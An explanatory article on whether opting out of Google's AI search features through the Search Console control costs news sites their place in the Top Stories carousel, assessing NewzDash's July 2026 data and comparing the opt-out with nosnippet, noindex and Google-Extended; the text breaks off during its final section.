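# Does opting out of Google's AI search features cost a site its place in Top Stories?

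## What are Top Stories and AI Overviews, and how did they come to overlap?

Top Stories is the row of news headlines, images and links that Google shows for searches about current events. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. On 28 July, Shehata reported in *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (2026) that Google had begun placing the Top Stories row inside some AI Overviews. Shehata inferred that sites using Google's new AI opt-out would probably lose their placement there, but Google had not confirmed this as of 1 August (*What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, Search Engine Journal, 2026).

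John Shehata founded and runs NewzDash, which sells visibility tracking to news publishers. He previously oversaw search strategy for Condé Nast magazines such as Vogue and The New Yorker. He calls the loss of a Top Stories place a "high-confidence interpretation, not a directly confirmed result". Search Engine Journal's news story *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (2026) brought the claim to a wider audience the day he published it.

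### A results page for a news search

When someone searches Google for a minister who has just resigned, the results appear in blocks. The first may be an AI Overview, a few lines or paragraphs written by an AI model, with links to web pages. If Google's systems classify the search as news-related, Top Stories appears next, as a carousel of cards that the reader swipes sideways. Each card has a headline, a picture and the outlet's name. The ordinary links follow, each with a page title and a line or two of text from the page, which Google calls a snippet.

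AI Overviews and Top Stories don't appear on every results page. The search-software firm Semrush found AI Overviews on 47% of Google results pages of all kinds, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, an article for the journalism trade title Press Gazette. Google's help pages say that Top Stories "may appear" when Google detects a news-oriented search. The section links to more articles on the News tab, which shows only news results.

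### How a site gets into Top Stories

Google considers news publishers automatically, so outlets don't have to apply, and its software picks the articles. Google asks sites to produce high-quality content and comply with the Google News content policies.

Under those policies, articles should carry clear dates and bylines, and the site should give contact details and information about its authors, the publication and the company behind it. Advertising and other paid material should not outweigh the site's own content, and readers should be able to tell what a sponsor has paid for. Google also bars several categories of material, including hateful, harassing, deceptive and sexually explicit content, and previews that promise details the article lacks. It may remove an article that breaks these rules, and a site that breaks them repeatedly or badly can lose its eligibility for Google's news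 features. The same pages can still appear elsewhere in Search if they meet the rules that apply there, so a site missing from Top Stories can still do well among the ordinary links.

Entry to Top Stories also used to depend on technical criteria. Google once favoured pages in AMP, a stripped-down format that loads quickly on phones, and later planned to consider page experience, which covers loading speed and similar measures. By 2022 neither AMP nor a good speed score was required, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *PSA*, which quotes Google's statement that compliance with its news policies would be the only requirement. Page experience remained a factor in ranking.

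Thousands of outlets are eligible for Top Stories, but the row holds only a few cards. Allsopp (2024), in *The Sites Dominating Google's Top Stories SERP Feature in 2024*, used NewzDash data on about 45 million search terms for which Google had shown Top Stories. The 1,000 most prominent domains took 97.3% of the listings. Allsopp estimated that Top Stories sent 200 million clicks a month to the top 100 sites alone. That is an average of two million each, though most of the 100 probably received fewer because the listings were so concentrated.

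Newsrooms care about Top Stories largely because of where it appears. Some years ago, researchers at Northwestern University's Computational Journalism Lab audited Top Stories by collecting Google's results for more than 200 queries. They wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that it often appeared at the top of the page. With traffic from Facebook shrinking, they thought Google's search algorithm might have become the strongest single influence on which news people read online. When Top Stories appears below a long AI-written answer, readers have to scroll to reach it, and some will have found what they came for before they get that far.

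### Google's AI features and how they use news

A language model's training data does not include this morning's court hearing. To answer questions about recent events, Google uses grounding, which means giving the model retrieved web pages to base its answer on. According to Google's guide for website owners, its core ranking systems first retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the search index. Its systems then review the specific information on those pages and generate a response with clickable links to supporting pages. The model can also issue several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. To be eligible for use in a response, a page must be in Google's index and able to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, and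 its owner must not have opted out.

An AI Overview may use facts from a news site's reporting, and it may also link to the site. Until July, as Search Engine Journal observes, the argument over opting out was about whether Google should be allowed to use a newsroom's reporting to answer questions that readers would otherwise have clicked through to the site to answer. The carousel now makes the link more valuable to the site.

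AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which answers questions and follow-ups with AI-written text and links instead of the usual list of results. On 3 June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode more than one billion. Both figures cover searches of all kinds, so they don't show how much people use the features for news. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors in July that Google had recently brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together into one search experience.

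Discover is a feed of suggested articles, mainly on phones, which Google fills according to each user's interests, without a search. For many newsrooms, it now matters more than the results page. According to NewzDash's analysis of more than 400 news publishers, reported by PPC Land, Discover supplied 37.03% of the publishers' Google traffic in 2023 and 67.51% in the last quarter of 2025. The feed now includes AI-written summaries, which Google calls "AI Overviews in Discover" and groups with AI Overviews and AI Mode as generative AI features of Search.

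Discussions of what a place on these pages is worth often use two measures, impressions and click-through rate. An impression is one display of a site's link or content to a user, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Suppose a regional paper's headline appears in Top Stories 2,000 times and 60 readers tap it. Its click-through rate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. If Google moves the Top Stories row to a spot where more readers notice it, the rate might rise to 4%, or 80 clicks from the same 2,000 impressions. If the paper drops out of the row, it gets no impressions or clicks there, wherever the row appears on the page.

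### The carousel moves into the summary

Until recently, AI Overviews appeared less often on news searches than on many others. In March 2026 NewzDash found them on 60.51% of the health searches it tracked and 38.23% of the technology searches, but on only 5.38% of searches for breaking news and major headlines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). Traffic figures partly fit this pattern. Press Gazette reported that the consultancy Define Media Group examined 15 large American news brands and found that breaking news was the only type of content whose Google traffic had grown since November 2024. However, most of that growth came from Discover, and visits from web search rose by just 2%.

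Barry Schwartz, who runs the trade blog Search Engine Roundtable, had already noticed exceptions. The blog's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) has screenshots from March of searches about the baseball pitcher Gerrit Cole and the carmaker Rivian. In both, an AI Overview appeared above Top Stories, the arrangement that newsrooms feared. The screenshots show one person's searches and don't measure how common this was.

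In May, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that AI responses to some questions about developing topics would now include a prominent carousel of articles. Its example was a question about Super El Niños, which brought up a little context followed by the carousel. Google reasoned that people who make such searches often want to read an article, but that some context and a range of options help them choose one. The carousel would also highlight a reader's Preferred Sources, the outlets they have selected in Google's settings. Google did not call the carousel Top Stories in its announcement, but others did once it began to appear.

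That happened in June. Lily Ray, a search specialist, posted an example on X, and Schwartz reproduced it in one browser session but not in others. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that the carousel held articles from The New York Times, Yahoo and others. Schwartz saw it again on 16 July, and the next day Google confirmed that the feature was fully live for mobile users in the United States. It appears only for some queries, and Schwartz, in *Top Stories roll out in Google AI Overviews*, expects Google to extend it to more users. Google's confirmation did not cover Britain, but NewzDash's tracking and tests by journalists provide evidence that British readers were getting the carousel too.

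Press Gazette staff were among those who tried to get the new layout, and on 30 July they got it at the first attempt by searching for "Burnham social care". The page opened with one introductory sentence from the AI Overview, followed in plain view by articles from the BBC, The Guardian and Caring Times, a trade publication for the care sector. A search for "funeral director sentencing" also produced Top Stories inside an AI Overview, and the most visible links were again to the BBC and The Guardian. Two searches are too few to show how common the format is.

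A Top Stories row can appear inside an AI Overview, as an embedded carousel, or in its own block on the results page, as a standalone carousel. Shehata lists the embedded cards' contents as headlines, images, source names and links, which Top Stories has always offered. In the results that NewzDash tracked, Google never showed both carousels together, and the embedded form accounted for roughly one in six of the American and British trending-news results that had Top Stories. A news publisher in the embedded carousel therefore appears higher on the page but doesn't gain a second slot. Shehata expects the higher position to bring more clicks, which is plausible, but had no click-through rates to compare the two carousels.

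Tobitt thinks that placing Top Stories inside AI Overviews could bring news publishers more visits, but also sees it as a sign that Google is increasingly using AI Overviews to summarise breaking news, which it had largely avoided. Greg Jarboe, a long-time search marketer, is more positive in Search Engine Journal's *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands* (2026). He compares the change with Universal Search, the 2007 overhaul in which Google blended news, video, images and books into its list of web links, and thinks that named outlets and direct links could help readers trust an AI-written answer. The two views are compatible, because a carousel can make an AI Overview more useful to newsrooms and, for the same reason, make it easier for Google to put AI Overviews on more news searches.

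Google also began testing the opt-out in June 2026. It is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, and lets a site exclude itself from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover.

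## What did the July 2026 report measure, and how far can its figures be trusted?

Shehata's report of 28 July measured how often Google puts the Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview. It used data from NewzDash, which tracks Google's results pages for searches on trending news. Among the results that included Top Stories, 15.5% in the US and 17.46% in Britain had the carousel inside an AI Overview. No other firm appears to have published a comparable rate, so most writing about how common the format is relies on these two percentages.

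### Large differences between kinds of news

Shehata also broke the rates down by category. Each figure below is the share of results with Top Stories where the carousel appeared inside the AI Overview.

| Category | US | UK | US minus UK (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35.05% | 31.52% | +3.53 |
| World | 31.79% | 18.90% | +12.89 |
| National | 20.82% | 16.07% | +4.75 |
| Technology | 18.25% | 11.09% | +7.16 |
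| Business | 17.54% | 17.30% | +0.24 |
| Sports | 16.45% | 21.05% | −4.60 |
| Breaking news, major headlines and homepage | 11.19% | 15.91% | −4.72 |
| Health | 1.52% | 0.00% | +1.52 |
| Science | 1.09% | not given | unknown |

About a third of the entertainment results had the embedded carousel, but almost none of the health results did, so a specialist outlet learns more from the rate for its own subject than from the overall rate.

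In the table, the American rate is higher in six of the eight categories with figures for both countries, but the British rate is two points higher overall. Britain leads only in sports and breaking news, which suggests that those two categories make up a large part of the British sample, or that the low American figures for breaking news, health and science lower the American total. Either way, the gap may come from the mix of searches that NewzDash tracked, so it isn't good evidence that Google embeds the carousel more readily in Britain.

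Shehata lists possible reasons for the differences between categories, including what the searcher wants, how fresh the story is, which sources are available and how sensitive the subject is, but says he would need data over a longer period to choose between them. Sensitivity alone doesn't fit the differences very well, since world news includes wars and disasters and has the second-highest American rate.

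NewzDash's percentage for carousels inside AI Overviews combines how often Google showed an AI Overview on a page with how often it put the carousel in the overview when there was one. A rate of 16% could mean that 20% of the pages had an AI Overview and 80% of those held the carousel, or that 80% had one and 20% of those held the carousel.

The firm's March figures, which Search Engine Roundtable published, give a rough idea of how often AI Overviews appeared. Health searches had the most of any category, at about 60%, so a shortage of AI Overviews can't explain why the embedded carousel was so rare there. Google was apparently showing AI Overviews on health searches but leaving Top Stories out of them. Breaking news searches had few AI Overviews in March, which seems to have left few places to put a carousel.

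The same comparison suggests that AI Overviews became more common between March and July. In March they appeared on 16.86% of world-news searches and 5.38% of searches for breaking news and major headlines. In July, 31.79% of American world-news results with Top Stories had a carousel inside an AI Overview, so at least that share had an Overview. For breaking news the minimum was 11.19%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the March figures cover all the searches NewzDash tracked in each category, while the July figures cover only results with Top Stories. It fits Tobitt's view that Google is using AI Overviews more for breaking news. Some of the new Overviews may be very short, like the single sentence that Press Gazette staff saw above the articles on "Burnham social care".

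### Why "1 in 6 news searches" is too high

Promoting the report on LinkedIn, Shehata wrote that "nearly 1 in 6 U.S. trending news queries" now had Top Stories inside AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal pointed out in its guide to the opt-out that the 15.5% figure applies only to results where Google displayed Top Stories. Including searches without Top Stories would lower the rate.

As an invented example, suppose NewzDash tracks 1,000 trending-news searches and records one results page for each. Google shows Top Stories on 600 of those pages, and on 15.5% of the 600, or 93 pages, the carousel is inside the AI Overview. The 15.5% is a share of the pages with Top Stories. As a share of all 1,000 searches, the figure is 9.3%, or about 1 in 11. If Top Stories had appeared on only 200 pages, the embedded carousel would have been on 31, or about 1 in 32 searches.

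The LinkedIn line would be right only if every trending-news search produced Top Stories. NewzDash's report doesn't give the share that did, so nobody can correct for the overstatement. It could be modest, because these searches were all about the news and the share may well be high.

The July report doesn't give the share of AI Overviews that contain a carousel, and it would be a mistake to read 15.5% as that share. If 250 of the 1,000 pages in the same invented sample had an AI Overview, the 93 embedded carousels would be in 37% of those Overviews.

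The share of results pages may also differ from the share of readers. A hundred thousand people may type one search and a few hundred another, and nothing in the published figures indicates that NewzDash gave the popular search more weight. The share of Top Stories readers who see the carousel in an AI Overview would be far higher than 15.5% if Google embeds it there mostly for the biggest stories, and lower if it does so mostly for minor ones. This could matter more to a publisher than the wording of the LinkedIn post, because a publisher's impressions depend on how many people search.

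The press mostly reported the denominator correctly. Tobitt described the American figure as a share of only those trending-news results that included Top Stories, as did Shehata when he spoke to Press Gazette. Jarboe's article in Search Engine Journal is inconsistent. The line under its headline wrongly applies the 15.5% to all American trending-news queries, while the body correctly restricts it to those with Top Stories. Tobitt's account makes a smaller error in the category figures, listing sports after world news as if it ranked third, when it came second in Britain and sixth in the United States.

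### How NewzDash collected the data

On the day of publication, Search Engine Journal noted that the report omitted the sample size, the number of searches and the dates of the data. Two days later, Tobitt supplied some of these details. The analysis covered the 30 days up to 28 July, included more than 17 million "Top Stories" and drew on results from more than 40 countries. NewzDash found the embedded carousel in only two of them, the United States and the United Kingdom.

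It isn't clear what NewzDash counted to reach 17 million. A "Top Story" could be a whole carousel or one article within it, and if each carousel held ten articles, 17 million articles would make only 1.7 million carousels. There is also no separate total for either of the two countries where the format appeared. Even so, chance is unlikely to be the main problem with the overall rates. If just 1% of the 17 million were American carousels, and each was an independent observation, the margin of error on 15.5% would be about 0.2 percentage points. In practice the observations aren't fully independent, since a tracker may check the same search many times in a day and keep finding the same layout.

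The choice of searches is a bigger worry, because NewzDash has not explained how it decided which topics were trending or which category each belonged to. Rates differ widely between categories, so a tracker that follows more film releases than court cases will report a higher overall rate. The 17.46% figure therefore can't be accurate to two decimal places as a description of British news searches in general.

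The American figure of 15.5% is also an average over 30 days, and Google was still rolling out the carousel for some of them. It confirmed the full American launch on mobile on 17 July. If, hypothetically, the rate had been 10% for the 18 days before the confirmation and about 24% for the 12 days from then on, the average would still have been 15.5%. The published figure could therefore be well below the true rate at the end of July.

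Google's confirmation, as Schwartz reported it, was for mobile searches only. Shehata doesn't name the devices that NewzDash tracked, so the mobile rate is also uncertain. The published American rate of 15.5% is the mobile rate if the whole sample was mobile, but the mobile rate would be 31% if half of the sample came from desktop computers and none of those pages had the embedded carousel.

Shehata also writes that Google is embedding the carousel in "a growing share" of results. That is true in that the format barely existed before June. Define Media Group had earlier written, in a blog post quoted in MediaPost's *AI Winks At News*, that Top Stories had so far been protected from AI Overviews. But the report gives only one average for one period, so it can't show how fast the share was growing or whether it had levelled off by publication.

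Other work on AI Overviews is documented more fully. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an academic audit from May 2026, has a methodology section that covers the web crawler that collected its results pages. News Dashboard, a competing tracker, reviewed American news results for 2025. For the leading keywords in each category, it reported how many results pages it had collected and what share of them had an AI Overview, so readers can see how many pages each percentage is based on. Neither project can be used to check NewzDash's rate, because both came before Google moved the carousel.

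### One carousel or the other

Shehata's other main finding, that the two forms of the carousel never appeared together, is less affected by the problems above. A different mix of searches would change how often the embedded carousel appears, but the mix would explain missing pages with both forms only if Google showed them solely on kinds of search that NewzDash didn't track. In a sample this large, even an uncommon layout with both should have turned up. The main doubt is whether the software could have recorded two carousels, since a program that stops looking after it finds one Top Stories row never would. NewzDash has not described how its tracker reads a page or how it distinguishes a carousel inside an AI Overview from one underneath it.

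The finding is also limited to the layouts Google showed in July, with whatever mix of sites was then eligible. It doesn't establish what Google would show if a site in the carousel had opted out, which Shehata treats as an open question.

The report also doesn't establish how much higher the Top Stories row has moved. The embedded form is clearly better for the outlets in it than the usual comparison, a page where Top Stories sits below a long AI Overview. But the standalone results in NewzDash's sample also include pages with no AI Overview, where Top Stories may already have been near the top. If Google added an AI Overview to such a page to hold the carousel, the headlines could end up roughly where they were before, or a line or two lower. To measure the gain, NewzDash would need to compare positions for the same searches before and after the change, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

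### A vendor's figures and the support for them

NewzDash has a commercial interest in the subject, because a new and poorly understood risk to Top Stories gives publishers a good reason to buy tracking. It advertises product demonstrations on the same page as the report, and Shehata mentions in a list of things to check before opting out that NewzDash tracks how often publishers appear in AI Overviews. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the full method published. So far only an outline has been made public, through a journalist.

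In the report's favour, Shehata repeatedly chooses the less dramatic interpretation. He stresses that the embedded carousel isn't a second placement and admits that he has no click-through rates to compare the two forms. (Search Console has since begun to report clicks from AI Overviews separately, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.) He also publishes the near-zero rates for health and science, which give outlets in those fields little reason to worry. The imprecise phrase about 1 in 6 queries comes from the LinkedIn post, and the report itself uses the correct denominator.

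Jarboe goes further and calls Shehata's data "the closest thing the industry has to ground truth". That may be fair, given how little other data exists, but his endorsement is not an independent check. He did not rerun any of the analysis, and the two men have known each other since at least 2006, when they spoke on the same conference panel about Google mixing news into its web results.

Kyle Sutton, who heads search and AI discovery at The Washington Post, is a more useful witness because a large news publisher has its own reasons to watch Top Stories closely. Search Engine Journal quoted Sutton's comment on Shehata's post: "Anecdotally, seems we're all seeing it a lot more often." The remark suggests that others in the business had noticed the same thing, and it supports the claim that the format was spreading in the United States. It doesn't show whether the rate was 5%, 15% or 30%, and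 people who have just read about a new layout are more likely to notice it.

Google confirmed that the embedded carousel exists and journalists reproduced it, so that finding doesn't depend on NewzDash. The either-or pattern is probably right for July, though it rests on NewzDash's tracking. The rates are a reasonable rough guide to how common the format was on the searches NewzDash chose to follow. The gap between entertainment and health is too wide for the known problems to explain easily, but small differences, such as the one between business and sports in the American column, are much less reliable.

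### What has changed since July

In August, Robby Stein of Google announced that link carousels for developing topics were also live in AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026). NewzDash's July rates cover only AI Overviews, so they leave out carousels in AI Mode.

The second change is geographic. On 15 October, Google announced updates to links in its AI features in a post by Budaraju (2026), *More ways to connect with the web from Search*. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, reported for the technology site Android Authority that the carousels for developing topics were going to more regions and languages. *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP published by Geo News, described the expansion as worldwide.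 Neither account names the countries or gives a timetable, but the July finding that the format existed only in the United States and Britain is almost certainly out of date.

It is unclear whether the rate has changed, because no newer figure from NewzDash or a competitor appears to be public as of 1 December. Shehata said the firm would keep tracking the embedded carousel across countries, categories and publishers. The American rate could easily have risen once the rollout had been complete for a full 30-day period. It could also have fallen if Google changed its mind about which searches suit the format, as it has often done with AI Overviews on news.

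A new count would face some problems that were smaller in July. AFP places the cards "directly below" AI Overviews, while NewzDash and Press Gazette describe them as inside, so trackers that drew the line differently would get different rates from the same pages. Google also said in May that some searches would show a similar carousel of discussions from forums and social media, and AFP reported in October that the news carousel could draw on such posts too. Counting every row of cards as Top Stories would therefore inflate the figure.

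According to Gangwar, the carousels also now prioritize coverage from a reader's Preferred Sources. A reader who has picked a local paper might therefore see different outlets from those recorded by an automated tracker with no such preferences. This affects the counts of which publishers appear more than it affects the number of carousels recorded. A newsroom considering the opt-out needs both figures, but neither is available for the embedded carousel outside the United States and Britain.

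## What does Google's AI opt-out switch off, and what does it leave on?

The opt-out takes a site's links and text out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Google says it doesn't affect the site's ranking in the rest of Search. The opt-out also doesn't stop Google from training AI models on the site's articles. To limit training, a publisher has to use Google-Extended, an older control that has no effect on AI Overviews.

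### The setting and its three choices

The setting's full name is the Search generative AI control, and it is in Search Console under Settings. It applies to one "property" at a time, meaning a site, or part of a site, that an owner has registered in Search Console. A property can be a whole domain, such as example.com, or a "URL-prefix property", which covers only the pages whose addresses begin with a certain string, such as https://example.com/sport/.

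Google's help page *Search generative AI control* describes three choices. "Include" lets Google link to the property in its AI features and use its content for grounding. "Exclude" stops both. "Inherit control from parent" copies the choice made for a larger property that contains this one, including any later changes. Properties start on "Include", or on "Inherit" if they have a parent, so a publisher that never changes the setting stays in the AI features.

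When a site owner chooses "exclude", Google stops showing links to the site in the three features, so the site gets no impressions or traffic from them. Google also stops using the site's pages as input for AI responses and previews. It expects the content to disappear within one or two days, though cached copies may last longer. The page gives no timeframe for opting back in, so a publisher that switches back to "include" after losing traffic can't be sure how soon its links will reappear.

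Google expects to update the list of features as Search develops, so an owner who chooses "exclude" today may also be opting out of features that Google hasn't built yet.

### What stays on

Google says it doesn't use the control as a "ranking or inclusion signal" in other parts of Search. A page that ranks third among the ordinary links should still rank third after its owner opts out. Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that the help page doesn't cover traditional features that appear within AI features, so it's unclear whether the promise applies to a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview.

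The AI Overview also stays on the results page. Google can still write it from other sites' content, which may look similar to the excluded site's, according to the help page. Suppose a regional paper reveals that the council has secretly sold a park, and three other outlets follow up the story. If the paper has opted out, Google can still summarise the sale from the other three reports and link to them, because the opt-out covers only the paper's own pages. The opt-out offers more protection to an investigation whose findings no other outlet has published, or to a column valued for its writing.

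Google may still use the excluded pages to power Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. The opt-out also doesn't override a publisher's choices in other Google services, such as Google Ads and Merchant Center, where shops list their products.

### Excluding one section of a newspaper

A site owner can choose different settings for different parts of a site. For example, a newspaper could keep its columns out of AI answers and leave its news reports in.

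1. The paper leaves its domain property, example.com, on include.
2. It registers https://www.example.com/opinion/ as a URL-prefix property. The new property starts by inheriting include from example.com.
3. The owner opens the control inside the new property and chooses exclude.
4. Within a day or two, a column at https://www.example.com/opinion/park-sale should drop out of the AI features. A news report at https://www.example.com/news/park-sale stays in.

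A property that inherits uses the setting of its closest parent that has its own. If the paper also registers /opinion/letters/, the letters are excluded along with the opinion section unless the owner sets them to include. If the paper later excludes the whole domain and then reverses that, the opinion section stays excluded because it has its own setting.

Addresses have to match exactly. In Google's examples, a property that begins with https:// is not the parent of one that begins with http://, and an address with "www" is not the parent of one without it. A newspaper also can't separate columns from news reports this way if both sit at addresses like example.com/2026/11/park-sale, because there is no opinion prefix to register.

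Google's help page explains how to change the setting for a child property, and its examples include subdirectories such as https://example.com/business/cats. This conflicts with PPC Land, which says the control works only for whole domains. Google doesn't yet offer a control for individual pages, which UK rules require by 3 March 2027.

In a large newspaper group, different teams may own different properties, and one team could opt out a section without telling the others. Google partly addressed this in October, as Schwartz reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (2026). The owner of the top-level domain now sees a notice when a child property overrides the parent's setting, but someone still has to open the control's page to see it.

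### Testing the opt-out on part of a site

Separate settings let a publisher try the opt-out on one section and compare it with the rest of the site. Suppose a newspaper's opinion section gets 10,000 clicks from Google in the month before the opt-out and 9,000 in the month after. If clicks to the other sections also fall by 10%, the likely explanation is a quiet month for news. If they hold steady, the opt-out is a more likely cause.

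Search Console supplies most of the figures for a test like this, but its report on AI features lacked an important one, clicks, until recently. When Google launched the report in June, it covered impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates, according to PPC Land. On 1 December, Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026) that Google had added clicks, groups of related queries and impression share. Google defines impression share as how often AI responses for a group of queries include a link to the site.

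Before changing the setting, a publisher can now see roughly how many clicks it would give up. Exclusion should reduce the section's clicks from AI features to zero, and the test would show whether clicks from ordinary results rise to replace them. There is no strong reason to expect them to replace all the lost clicks, because readers will often still see an AI Overview written from other sites above the ordinary results.

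The choice of section affects what a publisher can learn. Opinion is a fairly safe place to start, but columns probably appear in Top Stories less often than news reports do, so the publisher would learn little about the carousel. Entertainment would be more informative, since NewzDash found the embedded carousel in about a third of entertainment results with Top Stories. But the publisher would also lose more there if Shehata is right about the lost placement.

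### From a British test to a worldwide release

Google considered giving publishers such a control well before it built one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) describes a document from the US Justice Department's monopoly case against the company. Google had discussed six options, from doing nothing new to letting sites opt out of AI Overviews alone. As late as February 2026, according to PPC Land, a senior Google executive told a London publishing conference that keeping pages out of the AI features while ranking them normally elsewhere would be a huge engineering challenge.

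The test began less than four months later. On 3 June, Google announced that it was offering the setting to some site owners in the UK. The CMA, the UK competition regulator, imposed its requirement on publisher controls the same day. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) that the setting took effect on 17 June, so a British site that chose "exclude" before then had to wait for any result.

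In July the setting began to appear elsewhere. Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond the UK*, a post on a marketing agency's blog, collected reports of it in American and .com properties. On 31 August, Schwartz reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (2026) that Google was releasing it worldwide and that everyone should have access soon.

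When Shehata published his warning in late July, British sites in the test could already opt out. Many American publishers probably couldn't for another month, so the risk didn't yet apply to them.

### How the older controls compare

Before June, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to use tools Google had designed for other purposes. Most of those tools still work, and in October Google added the opt-out to a help page that also covers several of them. The table shows what these controls do according to Google's stated rules. "No stated effect" means Google doesn't present the control as a way to change that feature.

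| Control | AI Overviews | Ordinary results | Top Stories | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opt-out | Removes links and stops grounding | No effect | Standalone carousel: no effect. Embedded carousel: unconfirmed | No effect |
| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits training of Gemini models |
| nosnippet or max-snippet:0 | Keeps the page out | Page stays, without its text preview | Standalone carousel: no stated effect. Embedded carousel: unconfirmed | No stated effect |
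| data-nosnippet | Keeps the marked passages out | Keeps the marked passages out of the preview | No stated effect | No stated effect |
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page | Removes the page | No stated effect |
| Blocking Googlebot | Keeps the page's text out | Usually removes the page, though a bare link may remain | Removes the page in practice | Stops Googlebot from collecting new copies |

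The closest substitute for the opt-out is nosnippet, an instruction to search engines to list a page without a snippet. A publisher can put it in the page's code or have the server send it with the page. A related instruction, max-snippet, limits the snippet's length, and setting it to 0 removes the snippet.

Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* says the controls for featured snippets, the short extracts that sometimes appear above the ordinary links, also apply to AI Overviews. Only pages that can have a snippet are eligible for the AI features, so nosnippet also removes a page's link from them.

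The drawback of nosnippet is that it also removes the text below a site's headlines in ordinary results, which gives readers less reason to click. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining nosnippet*, puts the loss at up to 45% of traffic. Many sites may lose much less, but the figure helps explain why publishers wanted a separate opt-out, which removes a site from the AI features and leaves its snippets in place.

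For now, nosnippet's one advantage is that a publisher can apply it to a single page, such as a long investigation. But Google has to revisit a page before it notices the instruction, which can take anywhere from days to months, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. That is a long wait for a news story, so the publisher would do better to add the instruction before publication.

The data-nosnippet attribute lets a publisher withhold specific passages within a page. A reviewer could mark the paragraph with the verdict and leave the introduction available for previews. Google can't quote or summarise the marked text, but it can still use the rest of the article in an AI Overview and link to the page.

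The last two controls affect much more than AI features. A page with noindex disappears from Google Search entirely, including both forms of Top Stories. Blocking Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Search, stops Google from reading the page. Google may still list the address if other sites link to it, but without any text from the page. Combining the two is counterproductive, because Google can't see a noindex instruction on a page it isn't allowed to read. A news site that depends on search traffic would lose far more by using either control than a place in AI Overviews is likely to be worth.

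### Why blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from AI Overviews

Many publishers could reasonably think they have already opted out. Google's *An update on web publisher controls* introduced Google-Extended when the company's chatbot was still called Bard, and presented it as a way for sites to decide whether to help improve Bard and Google's other generative AI products. A site blocks it with two lines in robots.txt, the text file where sites set rules for automated visitors. The first line names Google-Extended, and the second disallows the whole site.

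Google's ordinary crawlers collect a page even if the site blocks Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own. The block limits what Google may do with the copy. According to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), the token covers the training of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and grounding in two products outside Search, Gemini Apps (the successor to Bard) and Vertex AI (a service for developers). It doesn't cover grounding in AI Overviews or AI Mode, which draw on the same index as ordinary search results.

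Suppose a newspaper that has blocked Google-Extended for years publishes a court report in the morning, and Googlebot collects it for the search index. When someone searches for the verdict at lunchtime, Google can ground an AI Overview in the report and link to the paper. The model can use the report without having trained on it because Google supplies the text along with the question.

The opt-out doesn't stop Google from training its models on a site's pages. If the same paper excludes its site but allows Google-Extended, Google can't use this morning's report to ground an AI Overview. It may still train a later Gemini model on the report, and that model could repeat some of what it learned without retrieving the page. Google-Extended limits the training of the models that generate AI Overviews, but not which pages Google retrieves to ground them. A publisher that objects to both training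 and grounding needs both controls.

A site that blocks Google-Extended to prevent training also gives up clicks from Gemini Apps, because one token controls both. Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026) quotes John Mueller, who works with site owners for Google, as writing that sites allowing Google-Extended can appear in Gemini Apps and receive clicks from there.

That link between training and grounding could soon affect more sites. In 2027, Google plans to support a robots.txt signal that would let a publisher refuse AI training by several companies at once. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is discussing the signal now. Unless a site has a separate rule for Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the signal as a block on that token. A publisher that only meant to refuse training would then apparently lose its links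 in Gemini Apps too, while its articles could still appear in AI Overviews until it also used the opt-out in Search Console.

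## Would a site that opts out lose its Top Stories place?

A site that opts out would probably lose its place in the embedded carousel but stay eligible for the standalone one. Google hasn't confirmed this for Top Stories, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. The prediction depends on how one reads a few sentences on Google's help page.

### The argument for a loss

Shehata's reasoning has three steps.

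1. Google doesn't link to an excluded site within AI Overviews.
2. The embedded carousel is a set of links within an AI Overview.
3. An excluded site therefore drops out of the embedded carousel.

If the first two statements are true, the third must be too. Shehata's answer is "almost certainly", though he calls the loss a high-confidence interpretation until Google confirms it or a publisher completes a controlled test. He told Tobitt it was "the most likely outcome", which is slightly weaker and probably closer to what the evidence supports.

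The first statement is Google's published rule, and a small experiment supports it for ordinary links. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) compares the same results page before and after one marketing site opted out. The AI answer had three links to the site before and none afterwards, while the site still ranked first among the ordinary results. The experiment didn't involve Top Stories.

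The second statement is less certain. It looks true on a phone, where the cards appear inside the AI Overview, and when Google announced the carousel in May, it said AI responses would include it. But in October the news agency AFP described the cards as "directly below" AI Overviews. If Google's systems treat the carousel as separate from the AI Overview, a rule about links within the overview might not apply to it.

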